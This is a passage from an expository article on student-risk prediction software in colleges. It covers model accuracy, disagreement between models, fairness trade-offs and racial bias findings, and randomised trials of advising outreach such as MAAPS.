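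Choosing a more complex model made little difference. The AUC was 0.88 for ordinary linear regression, the simplest of the six models, and 0.90 for XGBoost, the best. At a college with 33,000 students, linear regression would make 27,119 correct predictions and XGBoost would make 681 more. Preparing the data well mattered more. Linear regression had an AUC of only 0.76 when the researchers trained it on complete records of past students. Cutting those records short at random points, to resemble the records of students still partway through college, raised the AUC to 0.81. Adding more detailed predictors, such as grades in each term, raised it to 0.88.

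The models disagreed much more about individuals. Of the students whom linear regression put in the high-risk group, XGBoost put only 60 per cent in the same group. A neural network put half of the students in a random forest's riskiest tenth into a different tenth. The simple models agreed more, with linear and logistic regression sharing 86 per cent of their riskiest tenth.

Models can be equally accurate and still disagree this much because accuracy depends on the number of errors, not on which students they affect. In the example of 1,000 students, two systems could each raise 120 correct flags and 170 false alarms. They would share at least 90 correct flags, because only 150 students leave, but they might share no false alarms. They could therefore have identical recall and precision and agree on as few as 90 of the 290 flags each one raises.

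Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Rashomon effect in Educational Research* (2024) argues that educational data are especially prone to it because the records only approximate a complicated learning process. Choosing one of these models over another can also change which groups of students the errors affect.

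Some of the disagreement in Virginia is probably slight, since a student can land in a different tenth by moving from the 10th percentile to the 11th. But when software uses a threshold, a slight difference in score can decide whether a student is flagged. An instructor who disagrees with a borderline flag may be reaching the same result as another model that her college could just as reasonably have bought. Colleges therefore have good reason not to treat the software's result as the default in borderline cases. A college could also run two models and ask staff to look first at the students for whom the results differ.

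A model can also be wrong when it gives a student a very high or low score. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, looked for students about whom a model was confident but wrong. They counted a prediction as confident if the predicted probability of failing was at most 25 per cent or at least 75 per cent. Some such errors are unavoidable, but they found that a neural network made more of them than a random forest of similar accuracy.

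The researchers tested both models on three open online courses and three "flipped" university courses, in which students prepare online before class. The models made confident errors more often in the flipped courses, where they had no data on what happened in class. There, mistaken predictions of failure were about as common as mistaken predictions of success. In the online courses the percentages were small, but 2 per cent of a course with 15,394 students is more than 300 people.

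Galici and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the information needed to interpret students' behaviour. A student who often paused a video might have been struggling or thinking carefully, and one who seemed behind schedule might have been studying offline. The researchers tried to predict the confident errors from the same behavioural data but were not very successful, which suggests that another model would not solve the problem.

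### What LMS data add

In *Is Big Data Better?*, Bird, Castleman and colleagues tested whether colleges need click data to predict how students will do in a course. They used data on 226,784 students in 2,646 courses across Virginia's 23 community colleges, and predicted whether each student would finish a course with an A, B or C rather than a D, an F or a withdrawal. One set of models used only administrative records, such as previous grades and credits. A second used only data from Canvas, mostly from the first quarter of the course, and a third used both.

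| AUC | Administrative records only | LMS data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning students | 0.855 | 0.779 | 0.872 |
| New students | 0.728 | 0.775 | 0.825 |

Adding the LMS data made little difference for returning students. A model with 41 predictors, covering age and general academic record, already reached 0.841. The LMS data helped a lot for new students, because the colleges knew almost nothing else about them. The gain was smallest in maths courses, where students used Canvas least.

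These models were better at predicting success than difficulty. They flagged only 50.5 to 62.1 per cent of the students who later got a D or an F, or withdrew. Bird and colleagues broke down the results by grade for returning students, using the model with both kinds of data. That model flagged 78 per cent of those who withdrew and 62 per cent of those who failed, but only 37 per cent of those who got a D. It also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the students who got a C, compared with fewer than one in 20 of those who got an A. The errors were concentrated among students near the boundary between a C and a D, whose results a little help might change.

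Even so, the full models caught 23 to 37 per cent more struggling students than a simple ranking by grades or by total clicks. In *Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, Bird (2023) calls the models in use "reasonably accurate" at identifying who will succeed. That fairly describes how they rank large numbers of students, but a model that misses about four in ten struggling students cannot replace other ways of noticing them.

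More recent studies mostly support the view that LMS data matter when colleges know little else about a student, and the shift from clicks to marks in Lê and colleagues' models fits this. Phiri and colleagues got an AUC of 0.724 from early marks alone. Adding Moodle activity and a few demographic facts raised it to 0.740, but adding survey answers and the rest of their data lowered it to 0.681, probably because there were too few students for so many features. The Virginia data end in spring 2021, before AI agents could produce clicks on a student's behalf, so LMS data on new students may well be less useful now.

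### Other courses and other years

A model can work well on the students it was built from and badly on others. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) notes that attempts to make models portable between courses have had limited success, even with complex data and modern algorithms. Courses differ in how they use the LMS, and the paper suggests that models built on group averages hide differences between individuals. It proposes comparing each student with their own past behaviour instead. The idea comes from research on complex systems, which often recover more slowly from small disturbances when they are close to a sudden change. The method needs a detailed record of each student over time, which an instructor will not have in the first weeks of a course.

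The Zambian records show that the same mark can mean different things in different years of one course. In 2017/18, the average on the first test was 52.5 per cent and 36 per cent of students failed the exam. The next year the test average fell to 40.1 per cent, but only 20 per cent failed the exam. A model trained on the first year alone would have predicted more failures in the second, when there were fewer. In 2019/20, which the pandemic disrupted, the test average was 13.3 per cent and 63 per cent failed. Phiri and colleagues combined all four years before dividing the students into training and test groups, so their results do not show how well the model would work in a new year. They plan to test it on students from 2022/23.

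An instructor may know why the marks changed. If she set a harder test this year, she has good reason to doubt flags across the whole class that depend on that test.

Testing a model on a later term gives a more realistic estimate of its accuracy. In their LMS study, Bird and colleagues trained on terms up to autumn 2020 and tested on spring 2021. The new students in the test term differed considerably from those in the earlier terms, with an average age of 27 rather than 22. This makes the AUC of 0.825 for new students more impressive, although all of them attended colleges in the same state system.

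Colleges can also let a model adjust to each new year. *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors* (2026) tested this on two successive classes of a first-year maths course, with 307 and 323 students. Bayesian updating starts with the weights from the earlier class and revises them as data from the new class come in. In week three, this produced 22 per cent fewer errors and 38 per cent fewer missed students than starting without the earlier class's results. The gains were largest in the early weeks, when there was little new data. However, consecutive years of the same course are about the easiest setting in which to reuse a model's weights.

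A model that ranks students correctly in a new course can still be poorly calibrated, giving scores that are consistently too high or consistently too low. Research on this is at an early stage. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026), which covers three theoretical computing courses at two universities, describes its evidence on calibration as the first for the type of model it studies. Until there is more evidence, a college that buys a model built elsewhere should check it against its own past students before anyone relies on the scores.

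### When help makes a correct flag look wrong

All of these measures compare a prediction with what happened afterwards, so successful outreach makes the flags look less accurate. In the first example, 120 flags were correct. If advisers contact all the flagged students and persuade 30 of those 120 to stay, the college's records will show 90 correct flags and 200 false alarms. Measured precision will fall from 41 to 31 per cent, and recall from 80 to 75 per cent, although the predictions are the same as before.

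A flag can also discourage a student who would otherwise have stayed. If the student then leaves, the false alarm looks like a correct prediction.

The problem can get worse when the college retrains its model on these records. Suppose students with two missing assignments in week three usually get a call, and most of them then stay. The new model will treat two missing assignments as a weaker sign of risk. Next year's students with the same record may not get a flag or a call, and more of them will leave. Older records have this problem too, because instructors and advisers were helping some students long before colleges had the software.

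One solution is to run the model for a term without showing anyone the flags, then compare its predictions with the results. The flags can't affect the results this way, but staff get no warnings that term. Another is to choose at random which flagged students receive outreach, which also shows whether the outreach works. Many staff would object to leaving a student they believe is at risk without help, though the objection is weaker if the college cannot contact everyone anyway.

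Researchers can also compare students who received help with similar students who did not. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) uses a "doubly robust" form of this comparison to evaluate support guided by AI risk flags. This method combines one model of who receives support with another of how students would do with and without it, and the estimate is still valid if either model is correct. But it can adjust only for differences that the college recorded. If advisers tend to call the students who seem most willing to accept help, and nobody records that impression, the support will look more effective than it was.

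Instructors face the same difficulty when they judge the software from experience. An instructor who remembers that most of last year's flagged students passed may conclude that the flags are usually wrong. Unless she knows which of those students an adviser called, she cannot tell how many would have failed without the call.

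## Which students are wrongly flagged or missed

A system that misses 20 per cent of all students who leave may miss 10 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in another. To know whether its flags are fair, a college has to calculate the error rates for each group separately. It also has to decide what "fair" means, because researchers mostly use three tests, and the same flags can pass one and fail the others.

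### Three tests of fairness

A system has equal flag rates, which researchers call statistical parity, if it flags the same share of every group. A college can check this on the day the flags appear, because the test doesn't depend on what happens to the students later.

A system has equal error rates, or equalised odds, when its false alarm rate and its miss rate are each the same across groups. The false alarm rate is the share of staying students whom the system flags. The miss rate is the share of departing students whom it does not flag, so a recall of 80 per cent means a miss rate of 20 per cent.

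Equal calibration means that a score has the same meaning in every group. For example, among students given a 60 per cent risk of leaving, about 60 per cent in each group go on to leave.

For example, suppose a college has two groups of 100 students, and 40 students in group A will leave and 20 in group B. The model gives every student a risk of either 60 or 10 per cent, the scores are accurate in both groups, and the college flags everyone with a score of 60.

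| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Flagged students who leave | 36 of 60 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Unflagged students who leave | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| False alarm rate | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Miss rate | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The scores are equally calibrated for the two groups, but the flags fail the other two tests. Students who will stay are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A, and students who will leave are four times as likely to be missed if they are in group B.

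The college could equalise the flag rates by flagging 40 students in each group. It would have to remove the flags from 20 group A students who each have a 60 per cent risk, and flag 20 group B students who each have a 10 per cent risk. The number of flags would stay at 80, but only about 38 would be correct, compared with 48 before.

Equal error rates have a different cost. If r is the recall, f the false alarm rate and s the share of the group who leave, then:

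precision = rs / (rs + f(1 − s))

Suppose a system had a recall of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent in both groups. Its precision would be 73 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B, because the share of students who should be flagged, s, differs between the groups. An adviser would therefore need to know a student's group to judge how much to trust a flag. The system would also flag 44 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B.

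All three tests can hold if the groups leave at the same rate. If they don't, even perfect prediction would fail the test of equal flag rates, since the system would flag 40 students in one group and 20 in the other. With imperfect prediction, equal calibration and equal error rates also conflict. When groups leave at different rates, then, no vendor can supply a system that is fair by every definition, and a college has to choose which inequality to accept. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) credits the general proofs to Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and to Alexandra Chouldechova.

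### Who the flags miss at one Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues studied these trade-offs using records from a publicly funded college in Ontario, Canada. The college had bought a platform that chose its prediction model automatically, and college staff could see little of how the model worked. The researchers could not experiment on the model, so they built a replica. They used XGBoost because it builds tree ensembles, the type of model the platform had selected.

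The researchers used the records of 168,550 students entering their first semester, 97,599 of them domestic and 70,951 international. The replica predicted whether students would succeed from 46 features available at enrolment, such as high school marks, first language, age, gender and part of the postal code. It counted students as successful if they finished their programme within the permitted time, and as unsuccessful if they withdrew, failed or transferred. The researchers trained and calibrated separate models for domestic and international students, then tested them on the held-back records of 42,138 students.

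The calibrated model's AUC was 0.863, which is good for a prediction made before students have handed in any work. The paper reports rates of predicted success, so its "positive rate" of 75.6 per cent for domestic students means the model flagged the other 24.4 per cent. The table gives flag rates.

| Group | Flagged | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 24.4% | 43.8% | 7.9% |
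| International | 8.4% | 56.3% | 1.9% |
| Under 25 | 21.3% | 43.0% | 6.2% |
| 25 to 35 | 8.5% | 62.1% | 2.1% |
| Over 35 | 8.8% | 66.8% | 3.4% |
| Men | 23.0% | 40.6% | 6.9% |
| Women | 12.2% | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Gender unknown | 54.8% | 29.2% | 33.3% |

Domestic and international students resemble groups A and B in the invented example. The published rates imply that about 34 per cent of the domestic students and 16 per cent of the international students did not succeed, and that about four in five flags were correct in both groups. But a struggling international student was less likely to be flagged than a struggling domestic one. The model still missed more domestic students in total, roughly 3,650 compared with 1,550.

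The paper describes two composite students. The model flags a 19-year-old largely because of her postal code, her funding and her parents not having gone to college, although she is doing well. An international student is struggling with coursework in his third language, but the model scores him as likely to succeed because earlier international students usually finished. No adviser hears of him until he fails to register for the next term.

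The group of unknown gender combines students with non-binary identities, students who declined to answer and students with missing data. The test set contained only 42 of these students, so a college can't learn much from the group's error rates. The false alarm rate of 33.3 per cent looks high, but it represents six of the 18 who succeeded, and the paper's margin of error runs from 12 to 57 per cent.

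The researchers had trained the replica on balanced data, so its original risk scores were probably too high. Calibrating the scores to correct this reduced the number of flags and raised the miss rate from 37.4 to 43.8 per cent for domestic students and from 41.3 to 56.3 per cent for international students. The paper says the gap between the two groups widened "slightly", but it roughly tripled, from about 4 to 12.5 percentage points.

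### Six corrections that mostly moved the errors

A college that cannot change a vendor's model can still adjust the results. McConvey and colleagues tested six published methods for doing this without retraining the model or examining its internal workings. The table shows the effect on domestic (D) and international (I) students.

| Correction | What it does | Flagged, D / I | Miss rate, D / I |
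|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the calibrated results alone | 24.4% / 8.4% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| GetFair | Searches for a better single threshold | 20.6% / 8.4% | 49.9% / 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Readjusts the scores separately for each group | 24.4% / 8.4% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| Reject option | Changes borderline results according to group | 28.7% / 7.9% | 38.4% / 58.2% |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that a formula rates as biased | 24.4% / 8.8% | 43.8% / 55.1% |
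| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions that seem to depend on a student's group | 24.4% / 4.4% | 43.8% / 77.3% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a threshold for each group so that about half are flagged | 53.0% / 56.4% | 16.4% / 8.7% |

Two of the corrections favoured international students, who already had far fewer flags. The reject option method applies to students whose predicted chance of success is between 40 and 60 per cent. It clears those in the group it treats as disadvantaged and flags the others. The researchers' version treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged, so it cleared borderline international students and flagged borderline domestic ones.

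Bias mitigation applied the same rule differently. It trained a second model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, then altered 706 predictions for international students, the smaller group. Every change removed a flag, and together they removed nearly half of the group's flags. Judging by the published rates, about four in five of the students whose flags were removed did not go on to succeed. The changes "favoured" international students only in that the model predicted success for more of them. If a flag would have brought help, the changes took help away from a group whose struggling students the model was already more likely to miss.

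The researchers ran both methods again, this time treating the group with the higher flag rate as disadvantaged. The reject option now flagged 20.6 per cent of domestic students and 11.9 per cent of international students, and the gap between their miss rates shrank from 12.5 points to less than 4. But the reject option also missed more domestic students than before. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because its other steps also depended on the disadvantaged group being the smaller one.

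The paper's title refers to corrections that make a fairness measure look better without making students better off. Modification with bias scores did this for gender. It cut the gap between the false alarm rates for men and women from 3.5 points to half a point or less by removing most of the flags. A dashboard that tracked only false alarms would have shown a success, even though the miss rate rose from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent for women and from 40.6 to 73.4 per cent for men.

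Group-balanced conformal prediction nearly equalised the flag rates and missed far fewer students, but it flagged about half of all students. The paper calculates that at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The method would also wrongly flag half of the international students who were going to succeed.

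These results come from a simulation at one college, and the researchers could not check whether the replica's predictions resembled the real system's. The exact rates may be quite different elsewhere. The replica used no marks or attendance data from the current term, and the college had no record of which students had received help. The researchers also lacked the data to compare students by race, disability or income. The rule about group size was part of their own implementation, so another college might avoid that mistake by specifying which group is disadvantaged. But it would first need to know why the groups' results differ, and the study can't show whether international students do better because of selective admissions, better support or bias.

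### Racial gaps in American systems

The best-known American evidence comes from The Markup, a news site that investigates technology. In 2021 its reporter Todd Feathers obtained risk data from four large public universities that used EAB's Navigate software. The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) names them as Texas A&M, the University of Houston, the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of White students. Several universities used race as an input, and in some models it was a "high impact predictor", one of the variables that most influenced the score.

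The scores estimated a student's risk of dropping out if she stayed in her current major. A feature called Major Explorer showed how that risk might fall if she switched majors. According to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), experts feared that advisers would steer Black students away from science and mathematics. Universities rarely told the teaching staff and advisers who saw the scores how the software calculated them, and administrators at Texas A&M did not know that it used race. After the investigation, Texas A&M removed the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for models without race, but Houston made no changes.

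The Markup found unequal flag rates, which do not prove that the scores were wrong. If Black students at these universities were leaving at higher rates, a well-calibrated model would have rated a larger share of them as high risk. To find out how often the software was wrong about each group, researchers need to compare its scores with what happened to the students.

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, made that comparison for Black and White students at Virginia's community colleges. One of their models predicted whether a student would complete a course with at least a C, and the other predicted whether the student would earn a degree or certificate within six years. Neither model used race. Course completion rates were 69.4 per cent for Black students and 79.8 per cent for White students, and the rates for earning a degree or certificate were 22.4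 and 39.2 per cent.

The course model underestimated the risk to Black students relative to White students with similar scores. If the colleges had offered help to the lowest-scoring 30 per cent, 53.8 per cent of the White students selected would have completed the course anyway, compared with 47.2 per cent of the Black students. Some Black students just above the cut-off would therefore have gone unflagged despite being at greater risk than some White students below it.

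To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring White students in the selected group with the next Black students in line until the two groups' success rates were equal. When the colleges targeted the lowest-scoring tenth, this raised the number of Black students selected by 23.3 per cent and lowered the number of White students by 14 per cent.

This method may exaggerate the bias somewhat, because it compares averages for everyone below the cut-off. If a larger share of the Black students had very low scores, their average success rate would be lower even if every score were accurate. For the course model, the researchers also compared students within narrow bands of scores, and White students did better in nearly all of them, so that model is biased. The evidence of bias is weaker for the degree model, where 4.1 per cent of White students and 3.4 per cent of Black students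 in the lowest-scoring 30 per cent earned a credential.

The error rates point in the opposite direction. The course model caught 52.4 per cent of the White students who did not complete, and the share it caught was 15.1 per cent higher among Black students. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Black students who would succeed. The model therefore looks too harsh on Black students if a college considers only false alarms, and too lenient if it considers calibration. Both patterns can occur together because a group with more students in difficulty gets more flags, including more mistaken ones, even if its scores are slightly too optimistic.

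Bird and colleagues prioritise calibration because it determines who gets the last few places when support is limited. That is sensible for a tutoring programme with 100 places, but it would be a poor choice for a system that discouraged flagged students from taking harder subjects, because the harm would come from false alarms.

Training the model on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students did not reduce the bias, and neither did using separate models for the most popular courses. The bias was more than twice as large among first-term students, about whom the model has less information, as among returning ones. Black students were more likely to be in their first term, so the shortage of information explains part of the bias. The journal version, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025), also concludes that either model would direct too little support to the students it disadvantages.

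Models can also wrongly flag students who would succeed. In a national study, Denisa Gándara, Anahideh, Ison and Picchiarini (2023) trained several models to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of high school. Their data came from a survey that began in 2002 and followed students from high school, and covered 15,244 students, according to AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*. The models wrongly predicted failure for 19 per cent of Black and 21 per cent of Latinx students, as Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Algorithmic Bias Continues to Impact Minoritized Students* reports.

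None of the corrections Gándara's team tried removed the gaps. Hadis Anahideh told Education Week (2024) that adding more examples of successful students from different backgrounds was not enough. One reason is that admission test scores predict success well overall but are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* adds that the models often lack information about family support and campus atmosphere, which may matter more for these students. The Virginia researchers likewise suspect their records contain less of what matters to Black students' success. If so, better data would help more than another adjustment to the models' scores.

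### Whether to use race or income as inputs

One argument against using race is that it can do harm even when a college means well. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Universities Use Software That Assigns Race as a High Impact Predictor* quotes Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that "very, very few steps" separate good intentions from further harm. Race also gives the student and her instructor nothing to act on. She can lower her risk score by handing in a missing assignment, but she can't change her race or her parents' income.

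EAB replied that universities choose the variables themselves. One of its executives said the option to include race was meant to "highlight [racial] disparities and prod schools to take action". But a college can highlight disparities by comparing results across groups, without using race to calculate anyone's score.

The argument for including race is that a model can pick it up from other data anyway. Iris Palmer of the think tank New America told The Markup that software can infer race from combinations of postcode, high school and family income. Academic records also differ between racial groups. In Virginia, Black and White students differed significantly on nine of the ten most important predictors in the course model. Bird and colleagues cite research by Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, who found that models without race could still be biased and that including it could reduce the bias.

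Bird and colleagues found that adding race to the course model reduced the calibration bias without making the predictions less accurate, but adding it to the degree model made the bias slightly worse. This may be because race added information to the course model but almost none to the degree model. After accounting for the other variables, being Black still lowered the predicted chance of completing a course, with a weight of −0.3. The weight in the degree model was only −0.03 and could have been due to chance.

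Training separate models to predict degree completion for Black and White students made the bias considerably worse at most thresholds. Each model put exactly a tenth of its own group in the lowest tenth, so both groups were flagged at the same rate. Black students were much more likely than White students to be among the lowest-scoring when all students were ranked together, so equal rates removed some of them from the list of flagged students.

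Georgia State leaves race, ethnicity, economic background and zip codes out of its alerts, Renick told The EDU Ledger. This makes the flags easier to explain to students and prevents students from being rated high risk just for living in a poor area. It does not guarantee equal results, because grades and financial aid eligibility may also differ by race and income. The EDU Ledger notes that leaving out this data also prevents the system from detecting unequal access to advising or tutoring.

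The university could reduce that drawback by keeping students' race out of the scores and using it afterwards to check whether errors differ by race. Colleges that buy their software can do the same, since Bird and colleagues point out that most of their tests need only the predicted scores and the students' results, which a college can request without seeing the model. Adding race helped one Virginia model and hurt another built from the same records, so testing each model is a better guide than a general rule. If the test results are similar with and without race, a college has good reason to leave it out.

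### When a false alarm helps

A false alarm can help a student. AERA notes that models which wrongly predict failure for Black and Hispanic students may bring them more support. If every flag led only to an offer of free tutoring, the group with more false alarms would get more tutoring, and the group with more missed students would have more reason to complain. The Markup also accepted that the racial gap in EAB's scores would be less worrying if universities used the scores only to offer support.

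Teaching staff told The Markup that the software encouraged them to move high-risk students into "easier" majors. A Black student whom the model wrongly rated as high risk might lose a place in engineering that she would otherwise have kept. Renick says that Georgia State never uses its scores to exclude students from competitive majors such as nursing, which avoids one of the most obvious harms.

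Even a flag meant to help can do harm. McConvey and colleagues point out that a student who is doing well may take it as a judgement that she does not belong, and that the resulting meeting uses time an adviser could have spent on someone else. Until a college knows whether its own outreach leaves flagged students better or worse off, it cannot say which groups its errors hurt. A college that uses one score for both tutoring and advice on majors may be giving a group too few flags for one purpose and too many for the other.

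### Equal errors under unequal conditions

Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond "Fairness"* that comparing error rates misses the larger injustice, because educational software can reproduce inequality even when its errors are spread evenly. They object that fairness researchers often assume the software is beneficial and that the only task left is to share its benefits fairly.

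If students in one group leave twice as often as others because they work night shifts to pay their fees, a model could still pass the test of equal error rates by having the same miss rate and false alarm rate in both groups. Passing that test would not change the students' need to work nights. The flag might even make their situation harder to see, because it attributes to the student a risk that comes from a shortage of money. The Ontario college's definition of failure has this problem, since it gives the same label to a student who ran out of money and one who failed every course.

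The objection shows that a fairness test cannot settle whether a college should use flags at all or spend the money on grants instead. The tests are still useful, because a college with a limited number of advisers has to decide whom to call, and the miss rates show which students it is leaving out. McConvey and colleagues cite research by Lydia Liu and others which found that, where resources are scarce, helping more people can do more good than predicting more accurately whom to help. For the Ontario college, hiring more advisers might therefore achieve more than any of the six corrections.

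## What happens to students after a flag

A flag helps a student only if somebody sees it and gets in touch, the student replies, and the help fits the problem. Nottingham Trent University in England has unusually full records of these steps. Its software raises an alert when a first-year student goes 10 days in term without using any of seven university systems, including those for the course site, the library and the buildings. The limit is 14 days for students in later years.

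The Centre for Transforming Access and Student Outcomes in Higher Education (TASO) commissioned a trial involving 2,207 students who triggered an alert in autumn 2022. The figures come from TASO's *Final analysis report Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023), which still carries a draft heading. The software first emailed each student's personal tutor, who could opt the student out of the outreach. Tutors did this in a few cases, such as when a student was on a study break.

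The university then told 1,045 of the students to expect a call, and staff phoned each of them up to twice. Forty-one per cent answered. The other 1,162 got an email inviting them to request a call, but only 50 booked one and about 30 of those picked up. In the ten days after the alert, students in both groups attended 13 or 14 per cent of their timetabled classes. In each group, 41 per cent triggered another alert before the end of term.

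### Where the process fails

The process can fail before anyone contacts the student. MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success) was a trial of alerts and intensive advising at eleven American universities. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports that a few of the universities could not get an alert system working in the first half of the programme. At others, the software did not send alerts to advisers, who had to search the data themselves. At some universities, different offices used separate systems, so advisers had to piece the information together.

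Outreach can also come too late. In a similar trial at Sheffield Hallam University, the software flagged students after 14 days without activity, and staff planned to contact them a week later. TASO's *Final analysis report Learner analytics Randomised Controlled Trial (Sheffield Hallam University)* (2023) records that the students flagged in week 7 did not hear from staff until week 9. Some of them could have been inactive for about four weeks by then.

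Staff shortages make delays more likely. Six of the MAAPS universities lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year, and caseloads rose well above the planned 150 students. Some colleges do not follow up on alerts at all, according to *Early Alerts and Unintended Consequences* in On EdTech, a consultant's newsletter. The consultant used to warn clients that at least half of the early-alert projects he or she had encountered had failed by some measure. Colleges that hire a consultant may have more problems than most, so the overall failure rate could be lower.

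Many students don't respond. At four of the MAAPS universities, between a third and a half of the students had not met their MAAPS adviser in person after two years. Eight of the eleven universities assigned this adviser in addition to the student's usual one, and some students preferred the adviser they already knew or did not understand what the new one was for. Some universities responded by blocking students from registering for courses until they attended a meeting. This gets students to attend, but those who come only so that they can register may not say much about why they have fallen behind.

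A conversation also cannot solve every problem. The Open University student whose loan arrived late needed money, which a motivational call would not have provided. TASO recommends that universities record which services students use after the outreach. Without that information, a university cannot tell whether students ignored its advice or took it and found the tutoring unhelpful.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

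The best-known claim for engagement flags came from Purdue, which reported that students who took two or more courses with its Course Signals software were much more likely to stay at the university than those who took none. In 2013 the educational technologist Mike Caulfield pointed out that the causation might be reversed, because students who stayed longer had more chances to take such courses.

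An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 students start college and 200 leave after the first term. Each term, every student has a 50% chance of taking a course that uses the software, and the software has no effect on anyone.

| Courses taken with the software | Left after first term | Stayed | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| One | 100 | 400 | 80% |
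| Two | 0 | 200 | 100% |

The software looks extremely effective only because nobody who left after one term could take two courses with it. A fairer comparison would use only first-term courses. In that comparison, 400 of the 500 students with the software stayed, as did 400 of the 500 without it. Course Signals may still have improved retention, but Purdue's comparison cannot show that it did.

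Eastern Washington University compared students who answered its outreach with students who did not. This has a similar problem, because some students don't answer because they have already left. Those who do answer may also be better organised or more willing to accept help, and would probably have done better even without the outreach. At Nottingham Trent, researchers compared everyone in the call group with everyone in the email group, including the 59 per cent of the call group who didn't pick up the phone. Because the university had assigned the groups at random, the students in them should have been similar at the start.

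Comparing results before and after a college adopts a system is no more reliable. The Open University's *Using predictive learning analytics to improve student retention* describes the use of its researchers' software at the mechanical engineering faculty of the Czech Technical University in Prague. First-year dropout fell from an average of 37 per cent to 19 per cent, but the faculty may have changed its teaching or admissions over the same years. A comparison with a similar faculty that didn't use the software would have given some idea of how much dropout was falling anyway.

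The On EdTech newsletter describes a study at Oklahoma State University that used a better comparison. It covered 6,716 students in 18 courses, each taught by some instructors who used alerts and some who did not. Students whose instructors used alerts withdrew less often and got higher grades. The newsletter calls these findings "solid", and comparing students within the same course rules out differences between subjects. But instructors who send alerts may also give more feedback or answer emails faster, so the study cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of an attentive instructor.

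### The MAAPS trial

MAAPS avoided these problems by assigning students at random. In 2016 the researchers selected 10,946 new students who came from low-income families or whose parents had not graduated from college. Half were assigned to the usual advising. The other half were also assigned a dedicated adviser, who helped them plan their degrees and followed up alerts about their progress. These advisers usually had no more than 150 students each. The final results cover 10,037 students after six years, including those who moved to another college.

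| | Graduated: usual advising | Graduated: MAAPS | Graduated or still enrolled: usual advising | Graduated or still enrolled: MAAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven universities | 70% | 70% | 77% | 76% |
| Georgia State | 61% | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| University of California, Riverside | 78% | 77% | 85% | 80% |

Across the eleven universities, the programme had no statistically significant effect on either outcome. Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the research, judged the trial well conducted, finding that the two groups were similar at the start and that few students dropped out of the study.

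Only Georgia State had a significant gain. Its six-year results cover 964 students, and the 7-point rise in graduation had a p-value of 0.018, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 18 times in 1,000 if the programme had no effect. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four years the MAAPS students already had grade averages 0.16 points higher and had earned 6 more credits, or about two courses. Its data include all 1,037 students who took part at Georgia State.

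Rossman and colleagues tested two outcomes at each of the eleven universities and counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant. Even if the programme did nothing, about two of those 22 tests would be expected to be significant by chance. The two significant results were Georgia State's rise in graduation and Riverside's 5-point fall in the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled. The Riverside result had a p-value of 0.06 and depended on a small number of students, since 38 students in the usual-advising group were still working towards a degree in spring 2022, compared with 20 in the MAAPS group.

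The Georgia State result is more credible because it has a lower p-value and follows gains in grades and credits. Georgia State had also developed the programme and ran it for longer. The other ten universities stopped in 2019, after three years, while Rossman and colleagues give both 2020 and 2022 as Georgia State's end date.

Even there, the trial cannot show how much the alerts contributed, because students also received a dedicated adviser and a degree plan. Georgia State's MAAPS advisers did not contact students more often than advisers at the other universities did. Rossman and colleagues credit the quality of Georgia State's alert tools and support services, along with a central advising office that let the MAAPS adviser be the student's only adviser. The advisers' notes also show that they considered personal circumstances the software could not detect.

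The gain at Georgia State was concentrated among Black students, whose graduation rate was 55 per cent with the usual advising and 70 per cent with MAAPS. Among other students, the rates were 68 and 69 per cent. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students benefited partly because they had more contact with their advisers. But Black students averaged about two more interactions than the others over four years (23.3 compared with 21.2), which seems unlikely to explain most of a 15-point gain.

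Colleges may have read more favourable accounts of the trial. *Proactive Advising*, by the University Innovation Alliance, the group of universities that ran the trial, reported statistically significant gains by autumn 2019 at the three universities that had followed the programme most closely. *Four Years Later*, by Ithaka S+R, which evaluated MAAPS, reported that a year later there was no effect on degrees or persistence at any of the eleven universities, and no effect on grades, credits or other secondary outcomes at ten of them.

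### Trials of outreach and risk information

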